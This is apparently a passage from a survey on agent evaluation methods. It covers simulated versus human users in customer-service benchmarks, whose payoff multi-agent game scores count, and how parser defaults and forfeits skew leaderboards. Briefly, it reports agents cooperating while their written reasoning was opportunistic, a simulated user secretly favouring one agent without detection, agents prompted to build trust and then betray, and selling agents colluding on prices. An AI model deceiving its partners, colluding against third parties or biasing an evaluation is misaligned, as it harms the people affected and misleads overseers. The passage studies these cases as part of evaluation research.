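The choice of simulated user strongly affects the score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer. They ran 375 tasks from a newer version of tau-bench that adds telephone support and banking. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, check whether each simulated user had followed its instructions.

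| Model playing the customer | Agent's mean reward | Conversations in which the customer followed all its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | .779 | 61% |
| Gemma-31B | .737 | 85% |
| Gemma-26B | .720 | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .720 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .644 | 60% |

The same agent scored from .644 to .796 depending on the user model, and from .640 to .920 on the airline tasks. It attempted each task only once with each user model, so each mean reward is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. The order of neighbouring rows is therefore doubtful, but chance alone would rarely produce a range of 15 points. About half of that range is due to GPT-5.4-mini, and the agent's scores with the other six models are within eight points of each other.

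Some faults in the simulated user affect the agent's pass rate much more than others. In 134 conversations, the simulated user strayed from its goal, for example by giving up early or accepting something it had been told to refuse. This lowered the pass rate by an average of 52 percentage points. The most common fault, with 480 cases, was telling the agent too much too soon. One simulated user opened a call by giving its name and phone number, although it had been instructed to wait for questions. The pass rate was only 4 points lower on average when this fault occurred, and it was higher in more than half of the comparisons.

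A fault in a simulated customer that barely changes the score can still change what the benchmark measures. In successful conversations with customers who said too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions, so it earned the same reward for an easier job. On the telephone-support tasks, the agent scored .947 whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer, even though Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47% of those conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%.

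Jain and Sandhu point out that following instructions is different from behaving like a person. Real customers also give their name before anyone asks. Finding out whether simulated users are a good substitute for people requires a separate test with real people.

### Simulated customers compared with people

Two studies in 2026 replaced tau-bench's simulated users with human participants but kept the tasks, the agent and the automatic checks the same.

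| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 451 people in the US | About 40 in most of nine groups, across the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Tasks | All 165 | 18 shop tasks of varied difficulty |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 50% |

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three people attempt each task and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the user than when people did, and the researchers describe simulated users as an "easy mode". About 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. In one task,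 a person answered a request for identification with only a name and postcode and took eight turns to finish, while the simulated customer answered in full sentences and finished in three.

With four models that developers had trained to imitate people or play characters, however, the agent did worse than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. Instructing an ordinary model to act more like a person did not reliably help either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, but the agent's success rate with it moved further from its success rate with people.

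Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller average difference between simulated and human users, but larger differences at some levels of task difficulty. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded with 31% of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded with the simulated user 60% of the time, its success rate with US participants was only 39%.

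Part of the first difference probably comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. An agent will often fail a task five times in a row when its true success rate is 10% or 20%, and the task would then look easier with any new set of users. When the researchers made the simulated user less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different difficulty level. But selection cannot easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The agent averaged 68% on all the shop tasks, so a repeat with the same simulated user should, if anything, have raised those results.

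The gap also depended on who the person was. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white participants who mainly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who mainly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant. The agent's 50% success rate with simulated users almost matched its average with the white participants. But at individual difficulty levels, the simulated and real rates for that group differed by 12 points on average, and these errors happened to cancel out.

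Simulated users can also lead developers to work on the wrong problems. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. With simulated users, the agent was at fault in 49% of the failures and the user in 40%. With people, the agent was at fault in 24% and the user in 62%, often because the user misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might neglect how well it handles confused customers.

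Both studies paid people to play customers by following written instructions, and these participants had no money at stake. Zhou and colleagues also discarded conversations in which an automatic check found that the participant had played the role badly. Real customers may be more motivated or less patient than these participants, so 63.6% is itself only an estimate of how the agent would do in a shop.

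### Whether rankings survive

The usual defence of simulated users is that they are cheap, repeatable and the same for every agent. They do cost less than people. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, simulating the customer in all 375 tasks would cost between $2 and $69, depending on the model. The same conversations would take people about 60 hours at the pace Seshadri and colleagues planned for their participants. An evaluator would need far more conversations, roughly 1,500 with each agent, to reliably detect a five-point difference between two agents that succeed about 60% of the time.

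Scores earned with simulated users can be hard to repeat because a simulated user gives somewhat different replies each time and companies withdraw old models. A score from a withdrawn model can't be reproduced exactly. Seshadri and colleagues, for example, could not use one of the models from the original tau-bench experiments because its developer had retired it.

Testing agents under the same conditions is valuable if the simulated user makes every agent's task easier by about the same amount. Success rates would then be too high, but the agents would still be ranked correctly, which is all a buyer choosing between them needs. However, the simulated user could easily help some agents more than others. Suppose one agent asks careful questions, while another asks few but makes fewer mistakes once it has the facts. A simulated customer who volunteers everything hides the second agent's weakness,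 so that agent could score higher on the benchmark but do worse than the first with real customers.

To test the defence, researchers need to run several agents with both people and simulated users and compare the two rankings. The human studies can't do this because each had people talk to only one agent. Jain and Sandhu also used a single agent. Zhou and colleagues ranked simulated users, rather than agents, by how closely they resembled people, and found those rankings largely preserved when they repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent.

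Better evidence comes from search engines. *SimEval-IR* (2026) ranked ten search systems using simulated searchers and compared the results with rankings based on relevance judgments, which record how well each document answers a query. For simulated searchers that took relevance into account, the agreement (Kendall's tau) was at least 0.77 in all 12 comparisons, meaning that the two rankings agreed on the order of at least about 40 of the 45 pairs of systems. The order of the systems in the middle still depended on which simulated searchers were included. These results may not apply to conversations, because a customer in a conversation has much more influence on what happens next than a searcher scanning a list of results.

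Some simulated users are hard to tell from real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared records of real and simulated programmers working with coding agents and tried to pick out the real programmer. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulated customer that sounds human can still produce inaccurate scores, because it may abandon its goal or be too cooperative to expose the agent's mistakes. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several ways of simulating customers using 483 human conversations from the tau-bench study with GPT-5.2. The methods that produced the most human-like dialogue did not always best reproduce when and how the agent failed.

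*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of agent rankings. The researchers took 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as web apps, games and designs. Six simulated users replayed the sessions with agents, and the researchers compared each resulting ranking of the agents with a reference ranking. The simulated user whose ranking best matched the reference was not the one that behaved most like the original people. This gives the defence some support, since a simulated user apparently doesn't have to be the most lifelike to rank agents well.

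The same researchers also instructed a simulated user to favour one agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, yet none of the four existing methods they tried for checking simulated users detected the problem. Such favouritism could arise without instruction, because language models tend to prefer their own output when they act as judges. The danger is smaller in tau-bench, where success depends on the contents of the database and not on the customer's opinion.

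For customer-service agents, the claim that rankings stay the same whether users are simulated or human is plausible but untested, and the evidence from other settings is mixed. A simulated user is good enough for catching an agent that has become much worse since its last version, or for discarding candidates that are far behind. It is a weak basis for choosing between two agents a few points apart, because changing the simulated user can move one agent's score by more than that. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing many agents with simulated users, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with human users, and reporting whether the order stays the same.

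## An agent's own result and the result for everyone

When a customer-service agent exchanges the right keyboard, the shop and the customer both get what they wanted, so one success rate can stand for both. Bargaining is different. In the earlier example, where the seller's limit was $60 and the buyer's was $100, a price of $95 is an excellent result for the seller and a poor one for the buyer. A benchmark that reports one number for such a game has to count somebody's result, and it has at least four to choose from:

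- The agent's payoff is the points or money it has at the end.
- Its rank is its place among the participants, such as first of three.
- The joint outcome is what all participants obtain together, usually the sum of their payoffs.
- Its service to the person it acts for is how much it obtained for that person, out of what it could have obtained.

### One match, four results

An agent's own result and the result for everyone can conflict even in a very simple game. For example, two players might play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each choosing in every round whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. One player always defects. The other plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

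The defector wins the first round 5 to 0. Tit-for-tat then defects as well, and both players get 1 point in each of the remaining nine rounds, so the defector wins 14 to 9.

| Match | First player | Second player | Joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect against tit-for-tat | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Always defect against always defect | 10 | 10 | 20 |

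Always defecting looks like the perfect strategy when agents are judged by rank, because a defector gets at least as many points as its opponent in every round and so can never lose a match. But its payoff against tit-for-tat is only 14 points, less than half of what two tit-for-tat players each earn against each other. If the defector were acting for a client who is paid by the point, the client would be paid for 14 points even though the agent won. An agent that cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last would have earned 32, the most possible against tit-for-tat.

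The same thing happens in a small tournament. If two tit-for-tat players and one defector all play each other, the defector wins both of its matches and totals 28 points. Each tit-for-tat player wins none and totals 39. The defector therefore ranks first by matches won but last by points.

As with any average, the ranking by points depends on which players are in the pool. A lone tit-for-tat player in a pool with two defectors earns 18 points, while each defector earns 24. But if there are two tit-for-tat players, they each earn 30 points from their match with each other, which keeps them ahead until the pool contains twelve defectors.

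The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments with these payoffs around 1980 and described them in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Entrants sent in programs, the programs played a round robin, and Axelrod ranked them by total points. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, came first. It also won a larger second tournament, even though the entrants knew the result of the first. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after its opponent has defected. It therefore won no matches, and would not have come first if Axelrod had ranked the programs by matches won.

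### A prisoner's dilemma scored as a contest

A current benchmark makes roughly that change. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which language-model agents played four games, including a three-player, five-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players exchange public messages and then privately decide, separately for each opponent, whether to cooperate or defect. Every pair uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. At the end, the player with the highest total, or each player tied for it, scores +1, and the others score −1.

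| Course of the game | Points | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone always cooperates | 30, 30, 30 | +1, +1, +1 |
| Everyone always defects | 10, 10, 10 | +1, +1, +1 |
| Everyone cooperates, but one player defects against both others in the last round | 34, 27, 27 | +1, −1, −1 |
| Two players cooperate with each other, and all other choices are to defect | 20, 20, 10 | +1, +1, −1 |

The first two rows get the same score, although the players in the first earn three times as many points. The score doesn't measure whether the players managed to cooperate, which is the whole difficulty of a prisoner's dilemma.

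The rule rewards a player for finishing ahead of its rivals. Switching from cooperation to defection against one opponent adds 1 or 2 points to the player's own total for that round and takes 3 or 4 from the opponent's. Either way, the player gains five points relative to that opponent. In the original game, a player has to weigh the extra point or two against the cooperation it may lose in later rounds. In the contest, losing cooperation does no harm as long as the rivals lose as much. A player that always defects against tit-for-tat gives up 16 points to finish five points ahead, which makes sense if it only needs to win but is a terrible choice if it wants as many points as possible.

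Players still have some common interest because they can share a win, but it is mostly an interest in joining the winning side. Two players can beat a third by cooperating only with each other, as the last row of the table shows, so a player who defects against everyone can also lose.

The entrants tailored their agents to the game. One team, RLGaming, built an agent on GPT-5 and prompted it to cooperate early to build trust and then defect, as in the third row. The team also trained a smaller model, which tended to defect all the time. This model won only 1.9% of its 257 games, perhaps because, unlike other players, it found no partners.

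The win rates also suggest that full cooperation was rare. Three players who cooperate to the end always tie. The five ranked agents in the division for small models together won 302 of their 906 appearances, which is exactly the one-in-three rate expected if every game had a single winner.

The organisers consider this game one of their two most interpretable because no invalid move ever ended it early. The ranking may well be a clean measure of who finishes ahead. In2AI's agent, which won 97.9% of its 195 games, was clearly very good at that. But an agent could have the same win rate whether everyone earns close to 30 points per game or close to 10, so we can learn little from it about trust or cooperation. Average points per game would be more informative, and the environment already tracks points.

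### Games in which helping oneself means helping others

Another approach is to choose games in which an agent can do well for itself only by finding gains that it shares with others. The agent's own payoff then also measures cooperation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest based on this principle.

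Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which all ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2, and differed only in the software around it. The agents took part in five kinds of story: merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, friends choosing a pub, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing small games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Copies of the submitted agent played most of the characters in some runs, while in others the agent was a visitor among characters the organisers designed. Another language model narrated the events and worked out each character's return.

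The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible return in a scenario (0) to the highest (1), and only five clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points each.

The organisers ranked the agents by Elo rating, but this was less harmful than the ranking in *MINDGAMES*. In the first phase, the submitted agents earned their returns in separate runs, so an agent could not move up by dragging its own partners down. The ranking did not carry over to new partners, though. When the five leading agents and the baseline played together in a final round, the first-phase leader had the lowest Elo rating of the six. (Three voting rules put it fourth.)

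Using an agent's own return to measure cooperation works only if selfish moves lower that return, as the organisers intended. Smith and colleagues say that selfish moves "typically" did so, which leaves room for exceptions. In haggling, a merchant who fails to make a deal earns nothing, so a high return requires agreement. But once the two sides are going to agree, every further dollar for one merchant comes from the other. A high return can therefore mean that an agent is good at reaching deals, or that it is good at getting better terms at its partners' expense. In their theoretical account, the researchers suggest scoring an agent by the share of participants who end up cooperating, but the contest used individual returns.

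### Scoring the joint outcome directly

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure the joint outcome directly in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used a language model to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with two players, two choices per player and a payoff for each player in every outcome. The scenarios follow six standard games. A model plays both sides, and the result counts as a success only if no other outcome has a higher sum of payoffs. Across 15 models, the success rate was 61%.

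| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 35% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 61% |

A game theorist could treat the lowest scores in the first column as the best. Defection is the equilibrium choice in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, so Grok's 2% means that it almost always found the equilibrium. The low scores do not come from an inability to cooperate or to understand the game. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium in 91% of cases on average. A benchmark of strategic reasoning and a benchmark of safety could use the same scenarios and correctly rank the models in opposite orders.

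The best argument for scoring joint outcomes comes from the researchers' experiments with Chicken, the two-driver game described earlier. In one variant, the prompt told the models that the players could exchange messages beforehand, and in another, the players could sign a binding contract. Many models now expected the other driver to swerve, and went straight. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Going straight is the best reply to a driver who swerves, so a grader who looked at one player's reasoning could find nothing wrong with it, and would see the problem only by looking at both players' choices together.

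### What a joint total can hide

The most obvious objection is that a sum ignores how the participants divide it. In the bargaining example, the two sides can split the $40 very unevenly without changing the sum:

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Sum | Smaller gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 400 |
| $90 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 300 |
| $99 | 39 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 39 |

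The last two columns are common alternatives to the sum. One is the payoff of whoever does worst, and the other is the product of the players' gains, which favours outcomes that are both large and even. Adding payoffs makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both players, which is plausible for dollars but not for, say, one person's convenience and another's safety. The product doesn't need this assumption, because multiplying all of one player's gains by ten can change which outcome has the highest sum but not which has the highest product.

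Cobben and colleagues found that the three measures gave the same best outcomes in 90% of their benchmark's scenarios, and that all the differences were in Chicken. With the payoffs used earlier for that game, the sum is zero whether both drivers swerve (0 each) or only one does (−1 and 1). The other two measures are higher when both swerve. The product, with payoffs measured from the crash payoff of −12, is 12 × 12 = 144 when both swerve and 11 × 13 = 143 when only one does.

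This agreement is reassuring about *GT-HARMBENCH* but not about joint scores in general, because the benchmark's games are symmetric and give each player only two choices. That leaves few ways to divide a total unfairly, while bargaining over a price allows dozens.

A joint score also depends on who counts as a participant. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the two suspects do best together if both keep quiet, but if they are guilty, the police and the victims may prefer that they confess. The same problem arises in markets. Suppose two sellers can each supply an item at a cost of $60, and there are two buyers, one willing to pay $100 and the other $70. Competition pushes the price down to $61, and both buyers buy. If the sellers collude and charge $99, only the buyer willing to pay $100 does.

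| | Competing at $61 | Colluding at $99 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' joint gain | $2 | $39 |
| Buyers' joint gain | $48 | $1 |
| Everyone's gain | $50 | $40 |

A benchmark that tested two selling agents and scored their joint profit would count their collusion as successful cooperation. If the score also included the buyers' gains, collusion would lower it, because the second buyer no longer gets an item worth $10 more to them than it costs. Even this total can miss collusion. Without the second buyer, it would be $40 at either price.

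### Who contributed, and why

Even when agents share a goal and none can gain at a teammate's expense, a team's success doesn't reveal who produced it. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing world. The agents have different skills and have to work together, for example by mining ore, smelting it into iron and forging swords. The team passes or fails as a whole. Among the four models in the main comparison, Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 52% of the 100 main tasks.

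The researchers also measured what share of the team's actions were useful. They worked backwards from the action that completed the task, asking a language model at each round which earlier actions made the later ones possible. In one task, where a lumberjack supplied logs to a woodworker and a wizard, 12 of the team's 27 actions were useful, or 44%.

Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.320, and Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of agents' actions contribute to success. This overstates how wasteful the teams were, because every failed task counts as zero. Gemini teams completed 52% of tasks, and 61% of their actions in those tasks were useful. Multiplying the two gives about 0.32, so the low average mostly reflects the success rate. If only successful tasks are counted, the top two models switch places, because Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer tasks (45%) but 65% of its actions in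 them were useful.

This measure still describes the whole team. Twelve useful actions could be four from each of three agents, or twelve from one agent and none from the other two. The same backward trace could count each agent's useful actions, which an organiser would need to compare different agents on one team. That count would still be a rough guide to credit, because one well-timed message can help the team more than ten trips to the mine.

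Motives are harder to observe, because an agent that plans to betray its partners in the fifth round behaves exactly like a sincere cooperator in the first four. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two apart by separately scoring what an agent does, the reasons it writes down and what it says to others. They tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games. On the hardest level, where players have hidden roles or private information, the reasoning model GPT-5 pro scored 82 for behaviour, 92 for reasoning and 67 for communication, while GPT-5.1 scored 86, 86 and 84. The researchers found that several reasoning models, including GPT-5 pro, reasoned carefully about the other players but communicated badly with them. They also report cases in which agents cooperated while their written reasoning was opportunistic, which a cooperation rate would not have shown.

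Separate scores are useful for diagnosis, but they don't settle whose result should count. The behaviour score in *M3-BENCH* may draw on payoffs, wins, cooperation rates or deception rates, depending on the game, so a score of 82 can mean different things in different games. Xie and colleagues say that a higher score is not always better. The reasoning scores also call for some caution, because Claude Opus 4.5 assigned them and was one of the models under test, and because an agent's written reasons may not be the ones that determined its choice.

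### Agents that act for someone

The hardest objection to joint scoring is that many agents are supposed to take sides. A person who sends an agent to buy a car does not want it to give the dealer's interests equal weight. Lawyers and estate agents owe their clients a duty of loyalty for the same reason. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* applies this standard to AI agents. In one part, an agent buys a product for its user from a selling agent. In the other, it schedules a meeting for its user with an agent that prefers exactly the times the user likes least.

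The main score is the share of the available gains that the agent wins for its user. For a buyer,

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{buyer's limit} - \text{price}}{\text{buyer's limit} - \text{seller's limit}}$$

With limits of $100 and $60, the buyer's share is 0.75 at a price of $70, 0.125 at $95, and zero at $100.

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers against the same seller. Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, so the task-success rate was close to perfect. But the buyers' average share was close to zero for every model, meaning they paid about as much as their users could bear. Measuring the joint outcome would not have revealed this either, since any deal between the buyer's and seller's limits creates the full $40.

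Some of this is carelessness. In an earlier market simulation by Microsoft, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time. *SocialReasoning-Bench* therefore also scores diligence, by comparing each of the agent's steps with what a simple, competent negotiator would have done. GPT-4.1 scored low on both measures in 95% of the market tasks. The other three models usually took the right steps, such as gathering information and making counteroffers, but still got a poor price in about 90% of the tasks. Telling the agents to fight for their users helped only a little. GPT-5.4 improved the most, with its share rising by 0.12 in the market and by 0.21 in scheduling.

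These shares also depend on whether the tested agent is the buyer or the seller. The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, and it always made the first offer. Even when the buyer was also Gemini 3 Flash, the buyer's share was close to zero, so the seller's must have been close to 1. The same model could have received a nearly perfect score if the benchmark had scored sellers on the same conversations.

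An AI's loyalty to its user conflicts most sharply with the joint outcome when the stakes are high. In one *GT-HARMBENCH* scenario, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. If both sides follow Claude's advice, both are better off than in an arms race. But if the rival follows Grok's advice instead, the minister advised by Claude gets the worst outcome in the game. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models with each other, success rates fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

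A supporter of joint scoring can reply that an agent can be loyal to its client without taking the largest possible share of every deal. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat beats its opponent but leaves its client with 14 points instead of 30 or more. Microsoft makes a similar point about its own benchmark, which treats every negotiation as a single encounter. An assistant that bargains hard with a senior executive over a meeting time may get the slot but damage a relationship that its user values more.

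This reply works when the same parties will meet again and can respond to how they were treated. It doesn't work when a buyer will never see the car dealer again, because a generous agent then just costs its user money. It also doesn't protect people outside the deal. Two selling agents that keep prices at $99 serve their owners' interests and cooperate well with each other, but buyers pay more as a result.

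So scoring joint outcomes suits some purposes and not others. A company whose agents all work on one project should care about what they produce together. Someone choosing an agent to negotiate a purchase should care about their own share, and a regulator should count the buyers along with the sellers. A benchmark can serve any of these readers, but only if they know whose result it counts, because a deal at $99 is worth 39 points to one side, 1 point to the other and 40 to both together.

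## Forfeits, default moves and chance in game scores

Choosing whose result to count helps only if the result comes from how the agents played. When language models play a game, software has to convert each reply into a move, and it needs a rule for replies it can't convert. That rule can determine who wins, and so can luck, especially in a short tournament.

A score has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. A social deduction rating, for example, should be higher for agents that are better at working out who is lying. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) split this into two requirements. A benchmark has task validity if agents with the ability complete the task and agents without it don't. A social deduction game fails this requirement if an agent can win because its opponents typed illegal moves.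 A benchmark has outcome validity if the grader passes all the attempts that completed the task and no others, which isn't the case if the software misreads legal votes. Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks and found task validity flaws in seven and outcome validity flaws in seven.

### How a reply becomes a move

The competition behind *MINDGAMES*, held at the NeurIPS 2025 AI conference, left a detailed record of how these rules affect scores. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, and the organisers logged 29,571 games. In Colonel Blotto, one of the four games, a round runs as follows:

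1. The harness sends both agents the current score and asks each to divide 20 units among three battlefields, in a fixed format.
2. Each agent writes a reply.
3. A parser, the part of the harness that looks for the move, searches the reply for text in that format.
4. The harness checks that the move is legal, for instance that it uses no more than 20 units.
5. If the parser finds a legal move, the harness plays it. Otherwise, the harness applies an error rule.

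When an agent makes an illegal or unreadable move, an error rule can give it another try, make a default move for it, or declare a forfeit, which ends the game or counts as a loss. The four games used different error rules. In Codenames, two teams of two search a board of 25 words for the ones that belong to their team. One player on each team knows which words those are and gives one-word clues, and the other guesses. Secret Mafia is a six-player game similar to Werewolf, with two mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers.

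| Game | After an invalid move | Games with errors, open stage | Games with errors, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then a loss | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue ends the game at once | 85.4% | 38.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The harness plays "cooperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Secret Mafia | Votes: one retry, then elimination. Doctor and detective: silent correction | 77.9% | 50.3% |

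The prisoner's dilemma has no recorded errors partly because its rule turns every invalid reply into a legal move, cooperation. An agent that replies with gibberish therefore looks cooperative, and an opponent that defects against it gets 5 points while it gets none. Colonel Blotto's low error rate is better evidence of reliable play, because two invalid moves in a row lose the game. The three leading agents in the division for small models played 446 games of Colonel Blotto in the final stage without an error.

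### Winning because others fail

The organisers counted how often each leading agent made an error and how often it saw another player make one. These are some of the results for the small-model division in the final stage:

| Game and agent | Games | Games with its own error | Games with another player's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto, In2AI | 98 | 0 | 1 |
| Codenames, In2AI | 69 | 4 | 34 |
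| Codenames, STARS | 69 | 17 | 24 |
| Secret Mafia, RLGaming | 130 | 4 | 129 |
| Secret Mafia, Tungsten | 132 | 10 | 131 |

RLGaming's agent ranked first in its division of Secret Mafia. Most of the errors it saw were harmless, since the harness silently corrected them. But 61 of its 130 games ended because an opponent forfeited and 4 because it forfeited itself, so only half of its games ran to a normal finish. (The 50.3% in the earlier table is hard to square with 129 games out of 130 if both count every error. It is close to the share of forfeits in the three leading agents' games, which was 50%, 52% and 43%, so it probably leaves out most of the harmless errors.)

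Games that ended early because of an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with an expected 8 to 12. This is partly because the mafia, as in Werewolf, win once they match the villagers in number, and they start with two against four. If they kill one villager on the first night and another drops out after two invalid votes, the mafia win before the players have discussed much.

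Forfeits can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical two-player game, two agents play 100 games each against various opponents:

| | Own forfeits | Opponents' forfeits | Wins in completed games | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 0 | 40 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 70 |
| Skilled agent | 20 | 10 | 49 of 70 (70%) | 59 |

The careful agent plays at an average level and never breaks a rule, but many of its opponents do. It finishes 11 wins ahead of an agent that plays much better in completed games.

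If every agent received the same number of free wins, the ranking would not change, but score gaps due to strategy would shrink. If half of all games end in forfeits, an agent that wins ten percentage points more often than a rival in completed games leads by only five points overall. The agents' own error rates then matter more. The four leading small-model teams in Secret Mafia forfeited between 0% and 9% of their games, while Phoenix, a lower-ranked entry, forfeited 33%. The organisers therefore treat the Secret Mafia ranking as preliminary and say it mostly reflects which agents survived other agents' failures.

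They also propose a warning rule for other competitions. If more than about 30% of games contain an error, and the median failed game ends before half its expected length, readers should not take the leaderboard as a ranking of strategic skill. Secret Mafia appears to meet both conditions, and Colonel Blotto is well below the error threshold. Codenames is borderline, because 38.6% of its games contained an error and the failed ones ended after three or four turns, compared with an average of 6.5 for all games. The thresholds fit the four games they came from but have not been tested on other competitions.

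The competition's two overall measures also gave conflicting results. TrueSkill, the leaderboard rating, starts every agent at 25 and, like Elo, changes more after a surprising result. Total reward adds 1 for each win and subtracts 1 for each loss. In Secret Mafia, CerebrAI's agent won 41 games and lost 9, for a total of +32, but its rating was only 7.8. The leaders of the small-model division had totals near zero and ratings of up to 27.2.

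Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the two measures account for opponents' strength. An agent that always meets opponents of its own level wins about half its games, so its total stays near zero however strong it is. An agent that meets weak opponents can collect many wins that barely raise its rating, while a few losses to them lower it a lot. The organisers suspect that free wins also inflated some ratings, but that can't explain the gap by itself, because an opponent's forfeit also adds a point to the agent's total.

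### Missing answers that counted as moves

The default in the *MINDGAMES* prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate. In another version of the game, an empty reply counted as defection, with very different consequences. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected their own earlier paper, which had drawn conclusions from 1,855 games among seven models. They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Models that reason before they answer often used up the limit and returned nothing visible, and the parsers filled in a move without any warning. Kimi K2 Thinking was the worst affected:

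| Game | Move recorded for a missing answer | Share of Kimi K2's moves | What it looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim, a bluffing game | The lowest claim, 1 | 99.5% | A player that never bluffs |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% | A ruthless defector |
| Sealed-bid auction | Half of the item's value | 88.8% | A perfect bidder |

The default bid of half the item's value is also the equilibrium bid in this auction, so the model got credit for optimal play when it failed to answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, its opponents mostly cooperated, and no other model ever beat it. The original paper attributed this success to "strategic defection timing", but Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew that conclusion.

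The missing answers also distorted the ratings of models that had answered properly. Beating opponents that gave no answer at Strategic Claim raised their ratings by 43 to 176 points, while losing to opponents that defected by default in the prisoner's dilemma lowered them by 116 to 144. The researchers also withdrew a reported trade-off between two measured abilities because only four models had enough valid answers on both.

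A further mistake concerned the equilibrium of Strategic Claim. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points. Challenging a bluff earns 4 and challenging an honest claim costs 2, so a challenge breaks even when the probability $p$ of a bluff satisfies

$$4p - 2(1-p) = 0$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. Every claim from 3 to 6 is then a bluff exactly a third of the time. For example, a claim of 6 comes from every player with a 6 and half of the players with a 1.

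Players with low numbers (3 or less) bluff two thirds of the time in this equilibrium. The original paper gave the figure as 34%, which it derived from payoffs that differed from those in the actual game, and reported that the models' bluffing settled close to that figure. The recorded rate in the last two rounds was 34.4%, and this coincidental match made both the wrong equilibrium figure and the faulty data look right. The recorded rate was that low only because the silent models never bluffed. Among real answers, it was 52%.

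An error in the analysis software also produced a false result about wording. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had described Strategic Claim to two models in three ways, and reported that the two plainer descriptions eliminated bluffing. Their software looked for the moves in a field that the records of the plainer versions did not have, and when it found no moves it reported a bluff rate of zero. The corrected rates for low numbers are:

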